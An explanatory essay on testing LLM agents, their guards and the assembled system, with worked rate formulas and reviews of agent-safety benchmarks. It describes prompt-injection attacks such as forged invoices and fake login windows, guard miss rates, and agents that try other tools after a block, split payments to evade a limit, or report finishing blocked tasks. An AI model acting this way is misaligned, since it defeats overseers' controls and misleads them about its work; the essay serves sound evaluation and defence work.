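# Evaluating LLM agents, their guards and the assembled system separately

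## The model, the agent, its guards and the assembled system

An LLM agent is a large language model that acts through software tools. It can search a mailbox, edit a file, run a command or make a payment, and the result of each step feeds into the next. Because such actions can do damage, developers usually add guards, which are components that check the agent's inputs, outputs and planned actions and can block an action before it happens.

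A tester can run the agent with its guards switched off, give a guard a set of examples to judge, or run the whole system as a customer would use it. Each test produces a percentage, and the percentages are easy to confuse. The Singapore AI Safety Institute, in *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), likens the model to an engine and the system to the complete product around it, with filters, tools and stored knowledge added. It advises evaluators to test individual components when the whole system underperforms. If data leaks, for instance, they need to know whether it leaks during a tool call or in the final answer, because the fixes differ.

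### One request, from message to effect

Suppose a user writes, "Pay the plumber's March invoice, it's in my inbox." The *model* is the trained network that receives this text and produces text in return. It has no connection to a mailbox or a bank. It can produce a structured request for a tool, here a search of the inbox, but other software has to carry out that request, as Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains.

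That other software is the *harness*. It gives the model its instructions and a description of each tool, runs the search, adds the invoice to the model's context (the text it receives) and calls the model again. This time the model outputs a request to pay £240 to the account number on the invoice. The harness sends the request to the bank, which transfers the money. The harness then adds a confirmation to the context, and the model writes a reply to the user. The transfer is what matters for safety. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* similarly separates the transcript of a run from its outcome. An agent may end by announcing that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

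An *agent* is a model together with its harness. Hugging Face acknowledges that usage is not settled, and some products use "harness" for everything except the model, which would include the guards. A narrower sense that excludes the guards suits testing better, because a tester can then remove them and still have an agent. Defining the agent as the model alone would be too narrow, because safety can depend on the harness. *HarnessRisk* (2026), a benchmark of 128 sandboxed cases, tested 14 combinations of model and harness, and its ranking of models by safety varied markedly between harnesses.

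### Where the guards sit

A *guard* is any component outside the model that checks, changes or blocks an input, an output or an action. It may be a second trained model or a fixed rule. In the invoice case, an input filter would check the user's message before the main model receives it. Another check could screen the invoice, since an attacker can plant instructions in an email for the agent to read (an indirect prompt injection). A tool-call check would examine the proposed payment, including its amount and account number, before the harness executes it. An output filter would check the final reply, perhaps to remove the account number. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Guardrails and human review* groups its controls similarly and adds a pause for human approval before actions with side effects.

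Permissions and sandboxes are the controls closest to the point where an action takes effect, and they do not judge the user's intentions. For example, the agent's bank credential may not allow payments above £500, or the agent may run in an isolated environment without a network connection. *MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) classes access control, tool permissions and sandboxing as a separate branch of security engineering that its guards complement but do not replace. Whether they are classed as guards or as security engineering, these limits help determine which actions take effect, so a test of the assembled system has to include them.

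Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how several of these pieces work together in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Calls to tools that cannot change anything, such as file searches, run immediately, as do edits to files inside the user's project. Most other calls, including shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier that sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's prose or the results of earlier calls. The classifier's fast first stage gives a yes or no and is tuned to err towards blocking. A slower second stage reasons about the same material only if the first stage flags the call. After a call runs, a separate probe scans the result and adds a warning to the context if the text looks like an injection.

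The *assembled system* is the agent, all its guards, their order and wiring, and the permissions of the environment in which they run. Two systems could contain the same agent and the same guard and still behave differently because they are wired differently. In OpenAI's agent software, an input guardrail starts alongside the model by default, which saves time, but the agent may already have run tools when the guardrail triggers. Developers also differ on what should happen after a block. The guard in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) ends the run at once. Claude Code returns the refusal to the agent with a reason and lets it look for a safer route. After three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, it brings in a human. Kachuee and colleagues allow four verdicts: let the event pass, send feedback to the agent, ask the user to confirm, or block. When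 their guards disagree, the most restrictive verdict applies.

### What each rate describes

The *attempt rate* is the share of runs in which the agent tries a prohibited action, whether or not anything stops it. It describes the agent under the conditions in which it ran. The *effect rate* is the share of runs in which a prohibited action takes effect, and it describes the assembled system.

A guard's *miss rate* is the share of prohibited attempts that it lets through. The rate depends on the set of attempts as well as the guard, so a guard has no single miss rate. Anthropic found that its classifier missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions collected from real sessions, and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out.

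*Attack success rate* is the share of adversarial cases in which the attacker's goal is reached. It describes the assembled system if the guards are on and the agent if they are off, so the figure means little unless the report states which was tested. The report should also state the unit it counts. *RedTeamCUA* (2025), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, reports attempted attacks separately from successful ones. Its main results count an attack as successful if it works in at least one of three runs, and further results require two or all three, so the same runs can yield three different rates.

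Usefulness has two measures. *Task success* is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent or the assembled system completes. A *false refusal* is a legitimate request or action that the model refuses or a guard blocks. A guard that blocked everything would have a miss rate of zero, but almost no task would succeed. Kachuee and colleagues therefore seek the lowest attack success rate that keeps task success no lower than the bottom of the 95% confidence interval for the unguarded agent.

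False refusals and failed tasks need separate counts, because an agent may recover from a block. *TACT-Bench* (2026), which tests tool-using agents against threats that unfold over a conversation, compared two guard configurations. One blocked a call in 2.6% of harmless episodes and never permanently withheld an action the user had authorised. The other blocked a call in 24.7% of harmless episodes. It permanently withheld an authorised action in 101 episodes (8.1%), and 100 of those failed.

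All the safety rates above count an agent's actions, but harm can also come from something an agent fails to do. For example, a coding agent may use a secret key legitimately and then fail to delete it. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents*, examined coding runs that had passed their functional tests. With the model GLM-5.3, 56.92% of these runs left out a required safety step, while 30.00% contained a forbidden action. An attempt rate would miss the omissions, which were more common. A language model assigned the labels, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

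### How attempts become effects

For prohibited actions the basic measures fit together in one line:

effect rate = attempt rate × miss rate on those attempts

Suppose an agent attempts a prohibited action in 100 of 1,000 runs, and its guard stops 80 of those attempts. The attempt rate is 10%, the guard's miss rate is 20%, and the action takes effect in 20 runs, or 2%. Now suppose a different agent attempts the action in 40 of 1,000 runs, and its guard stops 20 of those attempts. The attempt rate is 4% and the miss rate is 50%, but the action still takes effect in 2% of runs.

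A test of the assembled system would produce the same number for both invented systems. So would any other system whose attempt rate multiplied by its guard's miss rate is 0.02, including one whose agent makes the attempt in 2% of runs and whose guard stops nothing. Yet the two invented systems need different repairs, and if both guards failed, the first agent would do two and a half times as much damage as the second. Developers have the same difficulty in ordinary quality testing. *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* (Mullen and Gunderman, 2026) describes teams that see a composite benchmark score move by a few points and have no idea why.

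The formula is true by definition if both factors come from the same guarded runs and use the same unit. The unit is easy to get wrong. For example, if a guard misses 20% of individual calls and misses are independent, an agent that tries three times in a run would get at least one call through in 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, of such runs. The factor in the formula is the share of attempting runs in which at least one attempt gets past everything between it and the effect. With several guards, this is their combined miss rate, which may differ from the product of their separate rates because they may fail on the same attempts.

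Dividing an effect rate by an attempt rate from a different run doesn't give a guard's miss rate. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) gave agents a simulated bank with a limit of $1,000 per transfer. In one regime, the environment blocked prohibited transfers and the researchers counted attempts. In the other, the environment let prohibited transfers complete and the researchers counted effects. For Llama 3.1, on requests that required some arithmetic first, the attempt rate was 82% and the effect rate was 41%. Dividing 41% by 82% gives 50%, but this isn't a miss rate, because the first regime blocked prohibited transfers and the second had no guard.

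The miss rate must also count attempts that never reach the guard's main check. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Is Not Authority*, tested AttriGuard, a guard that lets some tool calls through automatically and sends the rest to its main check, a closer review. AttriGuard let 57.5% of unauthorised actions through without that check. It blocked 36.3% of the total, or about 85% of those it checked. The miss rate is therefore about 15% for the main check alone, but about 64% for all unauthorised actions, and the formula needs the second figure.

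### Three evaluations and the tests behind them

A *static test* gives a guard recorded or constructed examples, and no agent reacts to its decisions. *StepGuard* (2026), for example, tested a guard model on single steps (84.8% accuracy) and on complete records of runs (83.0%). In an *in-loop test*, the guard's decisions affect what a running agent does next. *EMBGuard* (2026) used both methods to test a guard for embodied agents, such as robots. Its static test treated each recorded step as a separate item. Its in-loop test gave the guard's assessment of a risky step to the model that controls the agent, then scored the action that this model proposed.

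Feng and colleagues give a notation that helps distinguish static tests of a guard from tests in a running system. After t steps, the agent has a history τₜ = ((a₁, o₁), …, (aₜ, oₜ)), where each a is an action and each o is what the environment returned. The agent chooses its next action given the task x and this history, and a guard G returns a judgement G(x, τₜ). In a static test, the history is already complete. In a running system, the judgement can be fed back to the agent and change its later attempts. Some results can therefore be measured only in a running system. In *TACT-Bench*, for example, 91.7% of the episodes in which the more selective guard blocked a call still ended in a safe state, against 64.6% for the other guard.

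A *guards-off test* disables some or all of the guards. Kachuee and colleagues ran six benchmarks this way with an agent on GPT-5.6-Terra, and attacks succeeded in 27.1% of cases. The rate was 7.8% with only the guards inside each agent switched on, and 4.8% with all the guards on.

| Evaluation | Holds fixed | Varies | Can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent without its guards | Model, harness, tools and permissions | Tasks and attacks | How often the agent attempts prohibited actions, and how many tasks it completes, when no guard intervenes |
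| Guard on its own | A set of recorded or constructed examples | The guard or its settings | Miss rate and false refusals on those examples |
| Assembled system | Agent, guards, wiring and permissions | Tasks and attacks | Effect rate, attack success rate and task success of that configuration |

Researchers also combine these designs. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) kept one agent fixed and swapped the guards around it, so differences in the results came from the guards.

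Anthropic published all three kinds of result for one product in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The guard blocked 89% of 1,053 dangerous commands that Anthropic had prepared for a study of human reviewers. In a prompt-injection test that Anthropic commissioned from the firm Trajectory Labs, 0.09% of attacks on its latest models succeeded with permission checks bypassed, and none succeeded with auto mode on. The system's attack success rate can't be estimated by multiplying 0.09% by the guard's 11% miss rate, because the commands in the study were not the actions that the injections provoked. The zero is also weak evidence about the guard, because almost no attacks were left for it to stop. A guard's effect was easier to measure in the same test of OpenAI's coding agent Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol, where 19.03% of attacks succeeded with full access and 5.83% with automatic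 review.

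## The case for evaluating the assembled system

The simplest reason to test the assembled system is that it is what people use. A programmer who runs Codex with automatic review faces a different risk from one who gives it full access, and the relevant attack success rate for each is that of the system they run.

The harm an action does also depends on its surroundings. The request to pay £240 looks the same whether a plumber or a fraudster wrote the invoice. Whether anyone loses money depends on who owns the account, what the agent's bank credential allows and whether the bank can reverse the transfer. The Singapore AI Safety Institute gives the example of hallucination, a model's tendency to make things up. A general-purpose model might state a false historical fact, a customer-service chatbot might invent a refund policy, and an agent with access to payments might issue the wrong refund.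 A test of the model alone could count the fabrications, but it couldn't show which of them would cost money.

Some faults arise only from how components interact. Suppose a guard reads amounts in pence and the bank's software reads them in pounds. The guard would treat a request for 24,000 as £240 and approve it, and the bank would send £24,000. Each component could pass its own tests. The fault would appear only in a test that ran them together and checked the account.

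McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) point out in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that traditional safety engineering already assesses a system in its context of use, which for a self-driving car includes road layout, speed limits and weather. They call this "downstream" safety. Safety work on frontier models is typically "upstream", meaning that researchers ask whether a model could evade human control or explain how to make a bomb, regardless of the product it is used in.

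### Is safety a property of the model?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) generalize the point about context in *AI safety is not a model property*. They argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can answer a question about AI safety by looking at a model alone.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing. A phishing email is an ordinary email, which might tell the recipient to click on a link before a deadline. The malicious part is the web page or attachment, and the person who asks a model to write the email need not reveal it. The model may therefore have the same information whether the request is honest or criminal. It can write both emails or refuse both, and refusing both would rule out marketing and many other legitimate uses. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse must be mainly outside the model, at the places where attackers use its outputs. For phishing, the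 best defences are email scanners and blacklists of web addresses.

The argument would apply even to a model whose safety training worked perfectly, so it doesn't depend on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own rules. A model that refused to write anything false could still summarise true news stories for a propagandist, who would then add misleading context.

Testers therefore learn little from asking whether a model can be misused, because the answer is always yes. Narayanan and Kapoor want red teams (testers who play the attacker) to look for early signs of new attacker capabilities. They want third parties to lead this work, since a developer has little reason to discover a misuse that it can't prevent.

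Their essay is mainly about misuse, and they concede that the argument applies less strongly to many other failures, including accidents and prompt injection. They also accept that some outputs, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material, are harmful however they are used, and they want models to refuse those requests. They still see some value in red teaming and model alignment.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on the harm done by false refusals as well as on missing context, as a correction to their essay shows. They had originally listed non-consensual intimate imagery as another exception to their rule. A reader pointed out that the case fits the rule, because a model can't determine whether the person depicted consented. They agreed, but added that refusing all nude images is a worthwhile trade-off, whereas refusing all emails is hard to justify.

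Cullen O'Keefe, who writes about AI and law, replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024). He accepts a number of the essay's points and agrees that some safety measures belong in the system or its deployment, but he thinks others belong in the model and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. He claims only that changing the model is sometimes a sensible way to reduce a risk, which is narrower than his title suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor had already granted this for their exceptions, so the remaining disagreement is about how common the exceptions are. The correction gives O'Keefe some support, because it implies that model-level refusal can make sense when the harmless requests it also blocks have little value.

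The premise about missing information is also weaker for an agent than for a chatbot. An agent that can read the mailbox, open the link and look up the account has some of the context that is missing in the phishing example, although a determined adversary can still withhold the rest.

Where to put a defence and what to test are separate choices. One developer might train the model to refuse and another might install a filter, but both need to know whether prohibited actions still take effect. A test of the assembled system can measure this for either design.

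### What official evaluators recommend

Government evaluators agree that they should test AI systems as well as models, but they haven't agreed on how to test systems. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), records both positions in a summary from February 2026. It covers discussions in the evaluators' main forum, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which UK AISI coordinates and which brings together nine countries and the European Union.

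The network completed its first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July 2026. It covers tests of models that software can grade. It leaves out the tests most important for a guarded agent, which are agentic evaluations, adversarial tests of safeguards and tests of propensity (how likely a model or system is to behave in a certain way). Its instruction that evaluators should record whether safeguards were on or off, and justify the choice by the purpose of the test, also applies to guarded agents. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network's next documents will pay particular attention to agentic capabilities.

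The Singapore AI Safety Institute's guidance, which came out the same month, partly fills the gap. It begins with the risks of the particular system, including those that its guards don't address and those that would emerge if the guards failed. The evaluator then builds a test environment that resembles real use. The evaluator should have the same access as a user, with the same tools, guards and filters, and with any memory of earlier sessions that could influence behaviour. The environment must also be isolated enough that a test can't affect live systems. These two requirements conflict, so an evaluator of the invoice agent, for example, would need a simulated bank that responds as the real one does but moves no money.

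The test cases should reflect the system's purpose. For a system that writes medical documentation, the institute recommends summaries of consultations between clinicians and patients rather than multiple-choice questions. The cases should cover the relevant failures and levels of difficulty, and include harmless and malicious inputs from different kinds of users.

Evaluators measure both the outcome and the path the agent took to it. Outcome measures include accuracy, data leakage and attack success rate. Path measures include whether the agent used its tools correctly and how much of a task it completed. An agent can reach a good outcome by a bad path, for instance by paying the right invoice after reading private letters it didn't need to open. The path also includes any actions that the agent attempted and a guard blocked, which do not appear in the outcome.

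How strictly to score an agent's path depends on its workflow. If the workflow is fixed, the evaluator can check that the agent made its tool calls in the intended order. An open-ended agent may reach the goal by another legitimate route, so it makes more sense to check milestones and the final state, such as whether the right file changed. The institute also advises evaluators to compare what an agent did with what it claims to have done.

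No single pass mark suits every system. The guidance suggests naming some failures as unacceptable whatever the average score, and retesting until they no longer occur. For the rest, evaluators can compare the system with its previous version, a similar system or a person doing the same job.

Much of this advice draws on experience in Singapore. In 2025 the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority, ran a pilot that matched 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The rules required an outside firm to test the whole application rather than just the model inside it. The foundation said it focused on applications because they have to meet the standards of a particular setting and because their connections to existing data and software add points of failure beyond the model.

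The participants rarely used off-the-shelf benchmarks, except to test content safety in public-facing applications. Most had to find or create their own test data, and 13 of the 17 called this a major challenge.

Another lesson from the pilot was to "look under the hood", which meant checking an application's intermediate steps as well as its final output. An application at Changi General Hospital extracted facts from medical reports and recommended follow-up for the patient. The hospital first compared the final output with an expert's answer. The testing firm, Softserve, added two checks. One compared the extracted facts with a correct list, and the other ran those facts through the decision tree in the medical guidelines to see which recommendation should follow. The testers could then trace a wrong recommendation to a misread report or a misapplied guideline. The foundation considers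 such intermediate checks necessary for agents.

The pilot is better evidence of what testers do than of whether their tests find faults. The organisers deliberately did not seek access to the test results, so they can't say how many faults the tests found or missed. Little of the testing involved software acting on its own, since only three of the 17 applications used a language model to direct an agentic workflow and a human reviewed the work in 12.

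### One model, two harnesses

Even the result of a capability test can depend heavily on the harness around the model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to explore, infer the goal and plan. The score compares the player's efficiency with that of humans. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

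The two harnesses differed in what the model could carry from one move to the next. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, uses its Standard harness for models from every provider. This harness supplies all the information needed to solve a game, but the model must choose what to keep in visible notes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its models. It retains the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations (compaction), so the model can reuse earlier work.

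The two headline scores also came from different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts. ARC Prize published the full set:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

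At maximum reasoning effort, the choice of harness changed scores by about 36 percentage points. Scores varied by 45 points across effort levels with the Standard harness, but by only about three with the Provider Adapter. A researcher who tested only one harness would have reached a very different conclusion about how much reasoning effort matters, depending on which one they used.

OpenAI had already reported a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out the game again at each move. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and used compaction instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI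 benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra are consistent with this finding.

Both of Astra's scores are useful. ARC Prize now reports both, treating the Standard result as the fair comparison between providers and the Provider Adapter result as a measure of what a model can do with the features built for it. Comparing scores across harnesses causes confusion. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, so the comparable figure for Astra was 62.7%.

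ARC-AGI-3 measures capability and involves no guards, so it can't show that a system is safe, but it does show how a safety test could mislead. If a harness keeps erasing an agent's memory, the agent may fail at a harmful task that it would complete in a better harness. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) therefore recommends matching the harness to the claim being tested. Evaluators should use the strongest credible setup to estimate what a model can do, and keep the setup fixed when they compare models. To test safeguards, they should use the strongest credible attack for the kind of adversary they have in mind. Their report should name the model, reasoning setting, tools, harness and safeguards.

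It should also state the budget. OpenAI cites a UK AISI cyber exercise in which raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest limit tested.

### What a system result leaves open

Suppose testers plant a forged invoice in the mailbox and no money leaves the account. The model may have recognised the forgery, or a guard may have blocked the payment. But the agent may also have never found the invoice, or the simulated bank may have been offline. In those last two cases, the system would appear safe only until the problem was fixed. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that an agent's failure may reflect an ambiguous task or a broken harness rather than a lack of ability. The same caution applies when the task is harmful.

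Logs can narrow down the explanation, if the tester can get them. In the AI Verify Foundation's pilot, testers of four applications reported that they lacked detailed records from inside the application. Even a complete log can show that a guard blocked a payment but not whether the bank's own controls would have stopped it. To find that out, the tester has to rerun the case without the guard.

Another difficulty is that a well-guarded system should fail rarely, and rare failures take many test cases to find. Most testers in the pilot used a few hundred. With 300 independent cases, a failure that occurs 1% of the time has a 95% chance of appearing at least once, but one that occurs 0.1% of the time has only a 26% chance. For a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time, 10,000 prompts give a chance of 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, and reaching 99.99% would take about 92,000. A contributor to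 the pilot's report underestimates the problem when he writes that about 10,000 prompts are enough to catch such a failure with 99.99% confidence.

Realism also makes results harder to compare. The Singapore AI Safety Institute acknowledges that system results depend so much on context that deployments are difficult to compare. The problem grows when a test includes human users. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes a study of biological attack planning in which participants' expertise was more likely than access to a language model to affect their success.

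Finally, a system result describes one configuration, but a developer may later update the model, adjust a guard's threshold, connect a new tool or widen a permission. The Astra scores show how much changing the harness alone can affect results, and the same guard may have a different effect with a different agent. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. A provider that offers four models in three harnesses with five optional guards has 4 × 3 × 2⁵ = 384 configurations, before counting differences in permissions.

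The Singapore guidance recommends monitoring after release, a fixed set of cases to repeat, and agreed triggers for reassessment. Repeating the cases after an update can show that the effect rate has changed. If the update changed both the model and a guard, evaluators would need further runs that vary one while holding the other fixed to find the cause.

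## The case for evaluating the agent without its guards

The provider with 384 possible configurations has only 12 agents, since it offers four models in three harnesses. Each agent appears in 32 configurations, which differ only in their guards. A tester who ran the 12 agents without guards would learn something about all 384 systems. If one of the agents often tries to pay forged invoices, this matters to every customer who uses it, whichever guards they chose.

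Guards also fail. An update may disconnect a classifier, or a user may switch it off because it interrupts too often. If no other control blocks the agent's attempts, the effect rate then rises to the attempt rate. Tests with the guard on don't measure the attempt rate unless they record attempts as well as effects.

A blocked attempt is still evidence about the agent, because a guard that stops a payment doesn't remove the agent's tendency to make it. Similarly, arsenic remains poisonous when someone swallows it with an antidote. Philosophers say that the antidote masks the poison's disposition to kill.

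Attempts are also easier to observe than effects. Suppose an agent attempts a prohibited action in 10% of runs and its guard stops 99% of those attempts. In 300 runs, a tester would expect about 30 attempts but would have a 74% chance of seeing no effects. The tester could use the attempts to find which requests lead the agent to attempt the action and whether a new version of the agent has become worse.

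A tester can count an agent's attempts by running it with its guards off, as evaluators of frontier models sometimes do. The tester can also leave the guards on and log each proposed action before a guard judges it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that safety is not a property of the model alone. Both methods are compatible with that view because they test the agent with its harness and tools.

The argument assumes that a tendency measured in one setting carries over to others. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) distinguishes a capability, which is what a system can do, from a propensity, which is what it tends to do. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, offer some evidence that propensities carry over. They used prompts to push models towards one extreme or the other, such as seeking or avoiding risk, and estimated each model's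 position on a scale from its answers to one benchmark. These positions predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, and predictions improved when the researchers added measures of capability. However, the four propensities they studied were risk aversion, introversion, a preference for red over blue, and a readiness to answer questions beyond one's knowledge, none of which involved prohibited actions with tools.

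### The tool-access study

Yu and colleagues tested what happens when a model that could only talk about bank transfers is given a tool to make them. Their simulated bank limited each transfer to $1,000 and prohibited structuring, which means splitting a larger payment to get around the limit.

The researchers tested two open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run), Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, on the same prompts in three conditions. In one, the model had no tools and could only reply in text. In the other two, it had a transfer tool, and prohibited transfers were either blocked (the blocking condition) or allowed to complete (the permissive condition).

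The prompts were ordinary requests, not attacks. There were five types, a baseline and four designed to put different kinds of pressure on the model. These four described the transfer as an internal adjustment (ambiguity), required arithmetic before the payment (complexity), claimed an administrative override (authority) or described an emergency (utility). With 50 prompts of each type, three conditions and two models, there were 1,500 runs, which the paper calls scenarios.

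The main results combine attempted and completed violations in the runs with tools:

| Type of prompt | Llama 3.1 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 63% | 0% |
| Ambiguity | 85% | 76% |
| Complexity | 82% | 57% |
| Authority | 44% | 26% |
| Utility | 12% | 18% |

Yu and colleagues compared Llama's attempt rate on the complexity prompts in the blocking condition (82%) with its effect rate in the permissive condition (41%). They infer that the environment suppressed nearly half of the agent's unsafe intentions, and that a test counting only effects would underestimate the risk.

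### Where the 41% comes from

The inference fails because the permissive condition had no guard, which is also why dividing the two rates doesn't give a miss rate. If the two figures are the rates within each condition, the gap between them measures how differently Llama acted in the two conditions.

It's hard to see why Llama would have acted so differently. Yu and colleagues write that the agent received identical observations in both conditions, and they set the model to always choose its most probable output. The runs should therefore have been nearly identical up to the first prohibited transfer. Yet in the paper's example, the agent requests one transfer of $2,000 in the blocking condition and two transfers of $1,000 in the permissive one.

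The sample sizes suggest a simpler explanation for the gap. With 50 runs for each model, prompt type and condition, every rate should be a multiple of 2%. A rate of 41% would require 20.5 runs, and the 63%, 85% and 57% in the table are impossible for the same reason. All four rates fit a sample of 100, which is the paper's sample size for the comparison of attempts and effects, so they may be pooled from the two conditions with tools.

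Suppose Llama requested a prohibited transfer in 41 of 50 runs in each condition, and only the transfers in the permissive condition were completed. Then 82 of the 100 pooled runs would contain a violation and 41 would contain a completed one, which matches both published figures. The effect rate within the permissive condition would be 82%, and the agent would have behaved the same way in both conditions. The published figures are too few to confirm this, but under either explanation, the gap does not measure what a guard suppressed.

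The comparison between text and tools has a different weakness. A model without tools cannot make a prohibited transfer, so a rate of zero in that condition is guaranteed. The informative comparison is between what a model advises in text and what it does with a tool. According to the abstract, both models complied perfectly in text, but in the results Mistral's advice broke the rules on 2% of authority prompts, 18% of complexity prompts and 18% of utility prompts. On the utility prompts, its violation rate with tools was also 18%.

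The models are also old, so the rates are weak evidence about current agents. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, and Mistral 7B first appeared in 2023.

The difference between Llama's behavior in text and with tools still holds. Llama never broke the rules in text, but with tools it made or attempted prohibited transfers on every type of prompt, including in 63% of baseline runs. A test of its written answers alone would have missed this. Attempt rates can also vary widely with the wording of a request, as Mistral's did, from 0% to 76%.

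### Attempts and effects in the same runs

To measure suppression, a tester has to log both attempts and effects in the same guarded runs. If an agent attempts a prohibited transfer in 41 of 50 runs and a transfer completes in five of them, the controls fully suppressed the attempts in 36 of the 41 runs, or 88%. The tester needs to run the same cases with the guard off to find out whether the guard also changes how often the agent tries.

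Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, used a similar design with six newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. They gave the models simulated tools in six regulated fields, such as medicine and law, and asked for data that the rules put off limits. They ran each case without a guard, with a guard that silently logged forbidden calls, and with a guard that blocked those calls and removed personal data from the tools' results. They counted every attempt at a forbidden call, including those the guard blocked.

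Blocking made no detectable difference to how often agents attempted a forbidden call. The largest change for any model was 4.5 percentage points. But blocking reduced leaks, which are runs where the agent made a forbidden call and then included personal data in its reply. Under the standard prompt, leaks fell by between 6 points (Claude) and 31 points (GLM-4.7). Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that the guard limits the damage without deterring the agent.

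The fall in leaks is good evidence that the guard limits damage, but the evidence that it deters attempts is weaker. With about 252 runs per model in each mode, the test could not reliably detect differences smaller than 10 to 13 points. A more basic problem is that the agent discovered the guard only when the guard refused a call, and by then the run already counted as one with an attempt. Blocking therefore could do almost nothing to lower the share of runs with an attempt.

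A refusal could still have changed what the agent did next. Cartagena and Teixeira leave this to future work, but their early observations suggest that models differ widely. Some stopped after a refusal and others tried different tools. In extreme cases, a model reported finishing a task that the guard had blocked.

If an agent doesn't know about its guard, testing it without the guard should therefore give a reasonable estimate of how many guarded runs will contain at least one attempt. The test can't show how many attempts each guarded run will contain. It may also be misleading if the agent's instructions describe its guards or its memory includes earlier refusals.

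### From adopting an instruction to carrying it out

A single attempt rate can also hide how far an agent got. *MMA-SafetyBench* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) separates some of the stages. It has 1,083 cases in which an agent working on an ordinary task sees a deceptive element, such as a fake system alert in a screenshot or a false instruction in a document. A score of 5 means the agent's output matches the attacker's aim, such as a click inside the fake button. A score of 3 means the attack disrupted the agent without achieving the attacker's aim, and a score of 1 means the agent kept to its task.

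In one case, an agent was told to open a database of natural products, and a fake login window prompted it to approve access. The agent wrote that it would click the "Authorize" button, but the coordinates it gave were outside the button. Under a standard attack success rate, this would count as a failed attack, just as if the agent had refused. But the agent had accepted the instruction, and a model that gave more accurate coordinates would have clicked the button.

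Wang and colleagues therefore report a second measure, the semantic compromise rate, which counts scores of 3 as well as 5. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet on desktop tasks, the attack success rate was 42.58% and the semantic compromise rate was 78.95%.

Not all of the extra 36 points are near misses, because a score of 3 also covers abandoned tasks and output in the wrong format. Claude failed about 12% of the desktop tasks even when there was no attack. GPT-5, one of the nine models tested, assigned the scores. Its scores matched those of human reviewers in 290 of 300 cases, but most of the disagreements were between scores of 1 and 3, and that distinction determines the compromise rate.

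Even a score of 5 doesn't show that the attack had an effect. On web, desktop and mobile tasks, the benchmark checks only the coordinates of the proposed click, not whether the click took place or changed anything, so its attack success rate on these tasks is closer to an attempt rate. A complete log would record whether the agent accepted the instruction, what action it proposed, whether that action could have worked, whether the environment executed it and what changed.

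### The harness, the prompt and the tools

A guards-off test measures the model's behaviour only under the test's conditions, which include the agent's instructions, tools and harness. Dispositions appear under particular conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls stimulus conditions. A fragile glass, for example, breaks when someone strikes it.

Instructions alone can greatly change how often attacks succeed. Some of the default prompts in MMA-SafetyBench encouraged the behaviour being tested. The desktop prompt, for example, told agents to trust on-screen prompts as necessary steps. Averaged over nine models and five kinds of task, attacks succeeded in 55.20% of cases with the default prompts and 50.60% with neutral ones. When Wang and colleagues instead added a short instruction to refuse malicious or illegal activity, the rate fell to 19.54%.

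Cartagena and Teixeira found a similar dependence on the prompt. GPT-5.2 attempted a forbidden call in 69% of runs under the standard prompt. The rate fell to 27% when the prompt told the model to check that each action was authorised, and rose to 84% when the prompt encouraged it to use tools freely. A tester who reported only one of these rates could make the model seem safer or riskier than it is under other prompts.

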